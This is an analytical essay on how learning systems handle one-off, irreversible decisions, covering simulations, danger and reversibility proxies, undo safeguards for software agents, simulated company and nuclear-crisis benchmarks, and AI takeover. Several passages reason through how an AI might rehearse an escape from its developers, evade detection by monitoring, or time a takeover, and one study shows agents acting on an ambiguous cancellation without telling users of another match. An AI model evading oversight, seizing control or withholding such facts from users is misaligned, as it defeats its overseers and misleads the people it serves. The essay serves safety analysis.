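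If known physics governs an event, engineers can check the parts of a simulation separately. In 2012, NASA landed the rover Curiosity on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered craft. Nobody could rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker. But engineers tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, fired the engines on a stand, and used measurements of Martian gravity from earlier missions. They combined these results in simulations, and the landing worked on the first attempt.

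Separate checks are reliable only under the conditions tested. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But the new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, so one number became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. Investigators concluded that a simulation using the actual guidance unit and the new flight path could have exposed the fault.

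Events governed by computer code are easier still to simulate, because a container can run the code itself. But the simulation can miss consequences that depend on systems the developer left out. An agent practising on an exact copy of PocketOS's database would not discover that deleting it would also delete the backups, unless the simulation included the cloud provider's system for storing them.

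No comparable method exists for events that depend on how people and institutions respond. These include bank runs, even though they have happened many times. In 2008, customers withdrew about $17 billion from the American bank Washington Mutual over roughly ten days. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, after warnings spread through online messages. A simulator fitted to the 2008 run would have given managers far more time to respond than they had in 2023. Each customer's decision also depended on what the others seemed to be doing, so studying customers one at a time would not have revealed how fast the run would be.

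Language models can play the people in a simulation, and researchers already use them to staff simulated companies and act out nuclear crises. Developers can check simulated versions of routine conversations, such as those between an airline and its customers, against real records, but no such records exist for the first attempt by an AI system to seize power.

More simulated practice cannot make up for uncertainty about whether the simulation is right. Suppose a plan succeeds in 95% of simulated runs. The planner thinks it 60% likely that the simulation is right about how people will respond, and expects a 10% chance of success if it is wrong. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%. With a million more runs, the planner could estimate the 95% more precisely but would have no new evidence about the 60%.

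An AI system that wanted to rehearse an escape from its developers' control could test its methods on a copy of their security software, if it could make one. But it would have to guess how quickly the staff would notice, whom they would call and whether they would cut the power. Unless smaller incidents had already shown how the staff react, it could check those guesses only by attempting the escape.

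## Can warning signs and measures of reversibility stand in for the outcome?

Most drivers learn to keep their distance without having a serious crash, because they brake hard and have close calls often enough to learn from them. Developers can try something similar by training on a *proxy*, something frequent and measurable that stands in for the outcome that matters. A proxy can measure how close an agent has come to disaster, or whether the agent can still get back to where it was. The second kind works even if nobody has specified the disaster.

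### A network that predicts danger

The Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues kept returning to penalized events because they forgot the penalty. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied the same forgetting in a simpler game. The player stands on a hill and steps left or right each turn. Higher positions earn more, but there is a fatal drop beyond the top. The best strategy is to climb and then turn back near the edge.

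A standard agent, which used a neural network to estimate the future score of each move, quickly found a good policy but later lost it. While it played safely, falls shrank to a tiny share of its training data, and in the rest of the data, higher was better. Eventually it walked uphill from every position and fell again. Training it more often on the recorded falls did not help.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to disaster within a set number of steps. It works like this:

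1. After each disaster, the software stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe.
2. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. Disasters are rare enough to keep all of them, so the old ones stay in the training data however well the agent behaves.
3. The software subtracts the predicted danger, times a fixed weight, from the score that the main network learns to expect.

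In the hill game the weight was 40. Suppose a step near the top earns 1 point and leads to a state with an estimated future score of 20. If the fear model gives that state a 90% chance of disaster, the main network is trained to predict 1 + 20 − (0.9 × 40) = −15 instead of 21. All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. When the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, a five-step warning sometimes failed because by then no move could save the pole. A 20-step warning worked better. Agents with a fear model scored higher in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, but while they died less often in Asteroids, they died about as often in Seaquest.

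Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the fear penalty can lower the average reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger for a fraction ε of the time, the loss is at most the penalty's weight times ε. With a weight of 0.5, the loss is at most 0.005 if the best policy is in danger 1% of the time, but it could be as much as 0.3 for a job like firefighting, where ε might be 60%.

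The fear model stops an agent from repeating a disaster, but it offers no protection against the first one, because it has to learn from disasters that the agent has already had and that were recognized as disasters afterwards.

### Near misses

People can learn from disasters that nearly happened. Researchers generally define a near miss as an unintended and potentially preventable error with a neutral outcome, according to *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) warned that organizations' methods for interpreting rare events do not guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement about what an event meant.

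Airlines have this problem because fatal accidents are so rare. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four airports in which no aircraft collided on a taxiway. But at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision in eight of 148,883 encounters. Airline staff can take these near misses as proof that the system works, since somebody stopped in time, or as evidence that it is vulnerable.

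Both readings fit the data because the accident rate is the product of two numbers:

accidents per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes an accident

Eight near misses a month is 96 a year. If one in 1,000 such events ends in a collision, the airport can expect a collision about every ten years; if one in 100,000 does, about every thousand years. The surveillance measured only how often the events happen. Eight events without a collision rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision chance above 31% per event. To narrow this down, somebody has to record such events until some end in collisions, or calculate the chance from knowledge of brakes, visibility and reaction times.

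A count of near misses also depends on whether people report them. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found only 22 near misses in the hospital's reporting system for 2020, because most nurses did not follow the requirement to report them. A manager who rewards departments for low numbers may get fewer reports without getting fewer errors. An artificial agent trained to reduce the number of recorded near misses could also learn to avoid having them recorded.

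### Learning what cannot be undone

Learning from near misses requires someone to know which disaster they almost led to. Measuring reversibility requires less knowledge, since an agent can notice that a broken glass never becomes whole again without knowing whether breaking it is bad.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues turned this into a training method in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). They reasoned that if two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably lies between them. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. A dropped glass is always on the table before it is on the floor. A ball bounces back up, so if we pick a random moment when it is on the table and another when it is on the floor, the table moment comes first only about half the time.

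The training takes four steps:

1. The software records an agent's behavior and picks two observations from the same recording, no more than a set number of steps apart.
2. It shuffles them and remembers the true order.
3. A neural network estimates the probability that one came before the other, and the software adjusts the network towards the right answer.
4. When the agent later goes from one observation to another, the software treats the change as irreversible if the network is confident of their order, for example more than 90% sure.

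The method needs no rewards or hand-labeled data. Its mistakes come mainly from the agent's habits. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the bedroom, the network may wrongly classify the move from kitchen to bedroom as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's policy keeps changing and stays somewhat random.

They prove that an agent's chance of returning to a state is at most twice the rate at which the network expects to see the reverse order. If that rate is 1%, the agent returns at most 2% of the time under its current behavior. An agent that was trying to return might do much better. In one position in the box-pushing game Sokoban, undoing a push takes at least 17 moves. If the agent has only a 10% chance of picking each of those moves, it will almost never make all 17, so its recordings may contain no example of the return. The network's estimates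 in Sokoban were still highly accurate.

An agent can use the estimates to penalize irreversible actions, which still allows them if the reward is high enough. Or it can veto them and pick again until it finds an action that is reversible enough.

The network learned from random attempts to balance a pole, which lasted 20 steps on average. An agent that chose its moves at random, but with the veto, then kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. This task suits the method unusually well, because keeping the pole upright is almost the same thing as staying in a recoverable position.

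In Sokoban, only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one, for example because the target is next to a wall. A strict veto on irreversible actions would make those levels impossible. Grinsztajn and colleagues penalized such actions instead, and their agent learned to solve all 1,000 test levels consistently.

This kind of learning needs examples of permanent change, but they can be harmless, such as a box stuck in a corner. The random attempts at balancing ended with the pole falling, and the network learned from the steps leading up to each fall. If an event destroys the agent and its sensors, the recording has no "after" to compare with "before", and the network can only extrapolate from milder events that looked similar.

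### Penalties for closing off options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, ask how much an action closes off, as well as whether the agent can undo it. Their penalty compares the current state with a *baseline*, a state that represents how things would otherwise have been:

penalty = average over all states of the reachability lost compared with the baseline

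Reachability is 1 if the agent can certainly get to a state and 0 if it cannot. If an environment has 100 states and an action cuts the agent off from 40 of them, the penalty is 0.4. A simple test of whether the agent can restore the earlier state would give the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

The software multiplies the penalty by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. Suppose the agent loses 3 points for breaking either a vase or an egg. If it loses 1 point for walking around the vase, it walks around it. If it earns 50 points for making an omelette, it breaks the egg.

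The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent loses points for any permanent change, including changes other people make. In a simulated restaurant with a conveyor belt, such an agent took a dish of sushi off the belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never did anything, the agent may undo its own work. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken in the baseline world.

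Krakovna and colleagues solved both problems by asking what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They also simulated what would follow in each case, so that putting a vase on a conveyor belt counts as breaking it if the vase would break a few steps later. They tested this in tiny grid worlds, where a computer can list every state. The formula gives every state the same weight, so the penalty for losing access to the states in which a particular person is alive depends only on how many such states there are.

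### Learning the way back

A more direct way to find out whether an agent can get back to where it started is to train it to do so. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return to the start. Before each action, the second policy estimates how well it could return afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the software cancels the action and the second policy takes over. In the simplest version, the estimate is the probability of a successful return.

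On a small grid, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78%, and the agent took no longer to solve the task. A simulated arm that could knock a puck out of reach learned its task with half as many manual resets as usual. A simulated running robot that could jump off a cliff needed about a tenth as many as usual, and it performed better because it wasted less time at the bottom.

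The number of failed returns never reached zero in these tasks. Early in training, the return policy's estimates of which states it can escape are inaccurate, so the robot sometimes enters states it can't escape. Eysenbach and colleagues reduce this risk by training several estimates and, in the most cautious version, canceling an action if any estimate is too low. But the estimates improve through attempts to return that sometimes fail, and a real robot may not survive those failures.

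### Undo for software agents

Agents that work with ordinary software have an advantage here, because people can often tell from a tool's documentation whether its effects are permanent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that AI agents can call into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | 333 | 62.1% |
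| R1, restorable | The agent puts back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further step, at a limited and known cost, gives an acceptable result | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | 115 | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are rated irreversible, and many of the rest may belong in that class too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a more severe class and 6 moved to a milder one. The sample included all 31 tools originally rated restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class.

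Waghmare and Sufi then tried to undo some actions on harmless test files and databases, and found several ways to fail:

- Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit, but also erased everything a colleague had written since.
- In Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, the standard command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change and left the agent's in place.
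- Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but destroyed a row that somebody had added in the meantime.
- Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

In the first three cases the undo command ran without errors, so checking only that it ran would have missed the damage. An undo is safest right after the mistake, before other work depends on it.

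By default, their software asks the user for approval before any action in the three most severe classes. To see how often users would be interrupted, they replayed recorded sessions with a version that also asks before an agent sends anything out after reading data. Of 770 harmless sessions in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. Users who are asked that often may start approving actions without reading the requests.

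*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) automates this decision. Before an agent changes anything, the system searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, using a handwritten list of which tools reverse which. Each step gets a score, and the sequence gets the lowest of these scores. The system blocks the change if it finds no undo sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested the system with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models at the airline, where four of the six improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, most models did worse. The system often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are hard to reverse but may be what the customer wants.

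Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. One version of the system accepted only exact undo steps. The airline list had none, so this version blocked nearly every change, and the tested model's score rose by 0.087. In a separate run, the full system raised it by 0.080. Weak agents presumably make so many wrong changes to bookings that blocking nearly every change works about as well as choosing which to block.

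An agent's caution seems to depend on the information its tools return. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as canceling Sophia Silva's flight, with a tool whose description said the action was permanent. Sometimes two reservations matched the name. Of 36 earlier models, 6 canceled one in more than half of their runs when the search listed both, and 23 did when it showed one reservation and a count of two. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never canceled in either case. But when the search returned one reservation and gave no sign of another, these three canceled it in at least 93% of runs.

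Knowing that the action was permanent did not prevent this mistake, because the agents had no reason to think they had the wrong reservation. Making the action reversible did not solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier models a tool for restoring what they had canceled, models that had held back became more willing to act. When the count of two matches was shown, 12 of the 13 acted. Of those 12, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted, and users who don't know there is anything to undo can't benefit from the tool.

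Better planning cannot remove the remaining permanent effects. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes a request while an agent is working on it. If the agent has already done something irreversible that conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can satisfy that request in full. They suggest giving tools more ways to reverse or compensate for their effects, and leaving irreversible steps until late in a job. For instance, an agent booking a conference can draft every invitation before sending any.

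### Checking a proxy against the real thing

A weather forecaster can check a 70% forecast of rain by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast. Checking a danger score, such as a fear model's estimate that a state has a 90% chance of disaster, also requires comparing many such predictions with what followed, including some disasters. This is possible when the disasters are lost games or dented cars. For an outcome that can happen only once, the comparison comes too late, as it does for a simulator.

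Suppose a developer worries that an AI system might seize power, and counts every detected attempt to get around an access restriction as a near miss. After retraining, the count drops from 40 a month to 2. The system may be making fewer attempts, or it may have become better at avoiding detection. The developer can plant test violations and measure how many the monitoring catches, which gives some evidence about whether real attempts are going undetected. But no AI system has seized power before, so the developer has no data on how many attempts normally come before a takeover, or on whether a system capable of succeeding would make small attempts first.

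Reversibility is easier to check, since developers can test an undo procedure on something that doesn't matter, as Waghmare and Sufi did. The test is informative only if the real action has the same consequences as the test, which is often not the case when other people respond to the action. A government that has mobilized its army can send the soldiers home, but it cannot cancel the mobilization that a frightened neighbor ordered in response. Waghmare and Sufi's undo tests had a small version of this problem, involving colleagues who had kept working.

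### When waiting is permanent

An agent could not use even a perfect measure of reversibility to judge whether a permanent step is a good one. A heart transplant is about as irreversible as an action can be, and it saves lives. A donated heart normally lasts only a few hours outside the body, so a surgeon who waits until the next day to decide has also made a permanent choice.

Most of the methods above treat doing nothing as safe. The penalty of Krakovna and colleagues compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so an agent that lets a vase fall off a conveyor belt gets no penalty. It rescues the vase only if the task rewards doing so. Kang and colleagues' system can block a cancellation because it is hard to reverse, even if the passenger will lose the right to a refund by waiting past midnight.

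The value of waiting depends on what the agent could learn and how long the opportunity will last. Suppose a permanent step has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10. Taking it now is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. If waiting a day would reveal the result, the agent could take the step only when it would gain, which is worth 6 points on average. But if the opportunity disappears overnight with probability p, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − p), which is better than acting now only if p is below two thirds. If waiting would reveal nothing, it is worth 2 × (1 − p), which is never better than acting now.

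Surgeons know roughly how quickly a donated heart deteriorates because they have records of many earlier transplants. A government with a single chance to make peace with a rival has no such records for estimating p. It has to guess how long the offer will stand and what it would learn by waiting. It can't work out either from knowing that the agreement would be hard to reverse.

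## Does skill at repeated tasks carry over to one-off strategic decisions?

Some leaders seem to make one-off strategic decisions better than others, although none of them learned by fighting hundreds of wars. An AI system could not learn that way either, because there are too few completed wars, decades of national policy or seizures of power to train on. If an AI system ever becomes good at such decisions, it will be because skills from other tasks *generalize*, meaning they also work in situations unlike the ones it trained on.

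A rough calculation suggests that there are far too few wars to train strategic skill by trial and error. Suppose a skilled strategist wins 60% of evenly matched wars and an average one wins 50%. An observer would have to watch about 200 wars to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard. Training would take many more, because the algorithm also has to identify which of the thousands of decisions in each war affected the outcome.

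### Why it might carry over

Most of the steps in a one-off plan also occur in other plans. A government that wants peace with a rival has to work out what the other side needs, draft an offer, persuade its own parliament and respond to a refusal. Diplomats do these things all the time, and an AI system could practise each of them thousands of times. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control would probably have to write code, find security flaws and mislead people, and models already practise writing code a great deal.

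Models are also trained on accounts of past wars and coups, and they can reason before they act. A model can write down five plans, look for the weakest point in each and discard four, using only computing time. The agent in the cliff exercise could not do this because it had only a table of scores.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai (2026) thinks high-level strategy may be much easier to train than philosophy, partly because it is continuous with lower-level strategy, which is easier to train. Dai also thinks a strategically competent AI might realize that letting AI systems rapidly improve themselves is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. But if the AI's goals were bad, the same competence would help it take over.

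### Why it might not

Dai also points out that the main difficulty is that high-level strategy gets "sparse or absent feedback from reality" and depends on human evaluations. People can rate a twenty-year energy policy on the day they read it, and a developer can train a model on those ratings. This training rewards plans that look good to the raters, but it takes twenty years to find out whether those plans work.

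Practising the parts of a plan doesn't test the combination. In April 1980, American forces tried to rescue 53 hostages from Tehran. The helicopter crews, transport crews and commandos had all trained, but they had never rehearsed the full plan together. Three of the eight helicopters dropped out on the way, leaving five when the plan needed six, so the commanders called the mission off. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane on the ground and eight men died.

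Another problem is that opponents adapt. A negotiating trick that worked in a thousand exercises may fail against someone who has studied the same exercises. Go players adapt too, but a Go program can catch up by playing another million games.

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, based a forecast on these difficulties. "Short-term" AI, in their terms, makes products that people can judge on their merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. "Long-term" AI produces strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried them out. They expected AI to have a large advantage over people in short-term work but a much smaller one in long-term strategy, because large social systems are chaotic and beyond some point even a brilliant planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They concluded that people assisted by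 short-term AI could probably hold their own against a long-term AI, and illustrated this with an imagined competition between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a company run entirely by AI.

They supported this with test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of large companies had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that leading a company depends less on what such tests measure than medicine does. But executives' scores also rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 at the smallest firms to 0.6 at medium ones and 0.85 at the largest. The data also cover only the human range of ability.

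Part of the essay is out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but companies now use it to train models for a wide range of software work. That work is short-term by the essay's definition, so it fits the essay's forecast and doesn't settle whether skill at repeated tasks carries over to strategic decisions.

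A common reply is that human strategists also have to generalize from smaller, more frequent events, since no general has fought 200 wars, and that the side that generalizes better will win. This seems right for contests, but a plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to an opponent, and then being the better strategist of the two doesn't help. The 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran turned back because of helicopter failures, before it met any resistance.

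### Running a simulated company

Researchers have tested AI models as executives of simulated companies. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), models manage a lending company's finances for 132 months. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), they run a start-up for a year. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a company that sells software subscriptions for 500 days, and *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight competing companies in one market for the same length of time.

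| Test | Date | Best model | Its result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | Stayed solvent in 80% of runs | Two human experts, both solvent |
| He and colleagues | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million on average | $200,000 at the start |
| Chen and colleagues | Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million in its best run | Fixed rules, $15.8 million |
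| Yan and colleagues | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gain of $117,000 on average | Fixed rules, loss of $47,000 |

Companies have since released stronger models than any of these.

The models carry nothing over from one run to the next, so every run is a first attempt at that company. Repeating the test therefore lets researchers estimate how often a first attempt succeeds, which is evidence about generalization. A real company gets only one run, which may go badly.

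The best run is therefore the wrong measure for a decision that happens only once. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol ended its best run with $11.3 million, not far behind Fable 5, but went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three runs. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, although it finished even its best run with only $365,000 of its original $1 million. Someone who owns only one company might reasonably prefer Qwen.

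Three runs are too few to measure this risk. With one bankruptcy in three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 1% to 91%. All the runs also used the same random seed, which fixes many of the market's chance events, so we can learn little from them about how the models would do in a different market.

#### Learning during the run

Running a company for a year is also not strictly a one-off decision, because the agent makes hundreds of decisions and sees the results of many of them. In the start-up test by He and colleagues, about a third of clients are dishonest, and their projects require more work after the agent accepts the contract. The agent can identify these clients only by noticing that their projects keep failing. Each failure costs the company 35% of the promised payment and lowers its reputation, but the company can survive a few failures.

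Few models learned this lesson well. The software kept only the last 20 turns of the conversation, so an agent had to write down which clients to avoid. In two thirds of the runs, the notes did not mention avoiding any client. Dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. But even a model that learned to handle them perfectly would have learned by trial and error during the run, whereas someone signing a peace treaty cannot sign several to find out which partners are dishonest.

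The most impressive planning in these tests also relied on recent results. On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a program that projected the company's cash for the remaining weeks under different assumptions about how many customers would leave. One branch cut spending if the next week went badly. Comparing plans explicitly in this way could help with a one-off decision. However, Fable 5 had fitted the program to the previous week's payments and cancellations, and a one-off decision has no comparable earlier results to use.

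Chen and colleagues found that the two Claude models with the most successful runs also forecast their cash more accurately and used the word "if" more often in their notes than three weaker models. That fits the idea that planning ahead helps, but with only five models, it could just as well mean that the two Claude models are more capable in general. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. This suggests that the length of the task was not the only problem, although 50 days may be too short to earn back the cost of attracting customers.

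Habits from other work may even get in the way. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own programming tools, than in a bare-bones setup, and they took far fewer steps per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' instructions, written for software engineering, were responsible.

#### When conditions change

The lending company in Han and colleagues' test comes closer to an event without precedent, because the economy turns bad after several good years. Most failures came between months 40 and 60. GPT-5.4 examined the company's situation at the start, then did nothing in 99% of months until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, raised cash early and survived four runs out of five, while the 397-billion-parameter model from the same family survived only one. Han and colleagues report an overall survival rate of 16%, though the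 rates they list for the eleven models average 19%.

Both human experts built up a large reserve in the first 20 months and got through the downturn. This might show that people generalize better from experience, or at least that they did better than the models of March 2026. But there were only two experts, with more than 8 and more than 14 years in corporate finance. Two experts with the same lengths of experience had also checked the simulator for realism, and if they were the same people, they knew far more about the game than the models did.

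#### Rules that came from many tries

The simple fixed rules that beat every model in the test by Chen and colleagues set prices once, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. But the researchers had picked the settings by trying many combinations in the simulator. The result shows how much it helps to run the same company many times, which no founder can do.

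Yan and colleagues chose their fixed policy in a similar way, after a search over 75 simulated worlds. It beat five of the eight models but lost to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max. One explanation is that rivals in this market adapt, so a policy that did well in the search may not suit the competitors it later meets. But the two tests differ in many other ways. Yan and colleagues also chose the policy in markets with nine companies but used it in markets with eight.

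They also measured how the companies affected one another. They ran each market twice, once with a given model and once with the fixed policy in its place:

| | Effect on its own result | Effect on its seven rivals together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 |

Sol seems to have taken customers from its rivals, while rivals spent less when Astra was present. The effect of one model on a particular rival was fairly stable across runs for only 4 of the 56 pairs. A company that learned from one run how a certain rival reacts would often be wrong about that rival in the next.

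#### Had the models practised?

AI companies do not publish complete lists of their training tasks, so we can't tell how much similar practice the models in these studies had already had. He and colleagues call their simulation immune to contamination from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from existing text. That seems fair for a simulation that was new at the time, but a model could still have trained on other business games, such as the 2025 vending-machine simulation that He and colleagues name as their main inspiration. Han and colleagues removed names and dates from their data so that models couldn't recognize events such as the COVID-19 pandemic and remember the answer, but the models could still have practised the same type of task.

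A poor result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a model had practised similar games and still failed, its skill carried over even less than its score suggests. Good scores will become harder to interpret because developers can now train new models on the published simulations.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) tested models on decisions that are harder to take back. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from it. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was accidental.

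The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Games won | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back when there was no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. When there was a deadline, it became far more aggressive as defeat approached. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats.

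Until then, Gemini had read its opponent reasonably well, and the models generally predicted each other's ordinary moves well. But the decisive move came under different conditions from those that produced the record, and the predictions failed. This is probably the most direct evidence in these tests that skill at repeated decisions can mislead a strategist about the decision that matters most.

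This evidence comes from only a handful of games. GPT-5.2 lost six games, including all four without a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, all four would be among the six losses about 3% of the time. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines had different storylines, so something else in them may have caused part of the change.

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minor compromise to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. By contrast, both sides made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey.

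The models' training data certainly included accounts of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and Gemini's explanation of its own unpredictability cited the "rationality of irrationality", an idea from Cold War strategy. It is not public whether any of the models were also trained by playing crisis games. Rerunning Payne's simulation can reliably show that these models avoid concessions in it, but not whether that would be a good policy in a real crisis, because the opponents were other models and the simulation's rules decided who won. The best models available in December 2026 are also much more capable than these three, and might play differently.

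### Accurate forecasts and untried options

An AI strategist could have an excellent record and still be missing much better strategies. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (2026), an article in the journal *Strategy Science*, shows this with a mathematical model of a market in which every company lets an AI choose its business model. Each AI starts with a catalog of possible business models, perhaps trillions of them, and a set of theories about what each would lead to. In every period:

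1. The AI picks the business model that promises the highest value under its current beliefs, looking a limited number of periods ahead.
2. It observes the result, such as profit or market share.
3. It gives more weight to the theories that predicted the result well.

A company never finds out what a different choice would have led to. The article proves that a market of such companies settles very close to a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each company's strategy is then best according to its own predictions, and its predictions about what it actually experiences are almost perfect. Its beliefs about strategies it has not tried can be badly wrong, and no further experience corrects them.

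For example, suppose a company's current business model earns 5 a year. It considers an alternative and thinks there is a 1% chance that this would earn 10 and a 99% chance that it would earn 2. Over a planning horizon of H years, trying the alternative once is worth

0.01 × 5 × H − 0.99 × 3

compared with carrying on as before. The company gains 5 every year if the alternative is good, and loses 3 once if it is bad and the company switches back. The result is positive only if H is at least 60. A company that plans 50 years ahead will never try the alternative, even if it would really earn 10. Every year the company predicts a profit of 5 and earns 5.

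The agent with the dogmatic prior had the same problem. The test by Chen and colleagues may be a real example of good strategies going untried. They roughly estimate that a company in their simulation could have earned as much as $2.2 billion. If that is anywhere near right, neither the models nor the search that found the rules earning $15.8 million came close to the best strategies.

In the article's model, a human manager can get the company out of this state by adding a business model that was not in the catalog, which starts a new round of exploration. The article assumes, but does not prove, that humans can think of one and AI cannot. It supports this with a list of weaknesses in current AI, some of it based on research from 2023 or earlier, and leaves open whether they will last. It also shows that managers may not want to intervene, because experimenting is a gamble when the AI is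 already earning high profits. The article adds that companies run entirely by people get stuck in the same way.

Business strategy is a favorable case for learning because companies get new results every year. But the AI's beliefs about an untried strategy still depend on its initial beliefs and what it can infer from the strategies it did try. In a one-off decision, every option is untried. An owner who trusts the AI with such a decision because its annual forecasts have been accurate is relying on a record that covers only familiar options.

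### An AI system's own first attempt

In May 2026 Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, published the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. It is mainly about developers, who may get only one chance to make an artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe. A reader asked whether an AI trying to take over would face the same problem, and so would probably fail on its first attempt.

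Another reader replied that having only one try doesn't make a war especially hard to win, because the other side has only one try too. The attacker only has to make fewer serious mistakes than the defender. Yudkowsky's own example of the invasion of France in 1940 illustrates this. France had spent years fortifying its border and expected the Ardennes forest to slow any attack. Germany's plan was also a one-off, but it worked. Its army came through the forest quickly, and France never got a second chance to plan its defenses.

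This answer is right that a lack of practice can't make both sides likely to lose a contest that one of them must win. But the odds need not be even, because an AI system and its developers would have different advantages. The AI could choose when to act, and it could learn a lot about its developers' methods from published research. But the developers control the hardware, and they can stage fake opportunities to escape, so the AI can't be sure whether an opportunity is real. If it waits until it is stronger, the developers may retrain or replace it in the meantime. One commenter on Dai's post expects that the first AI systems able to take over will not yet be decisively superintelligent. In that case, the margin for error would be small.

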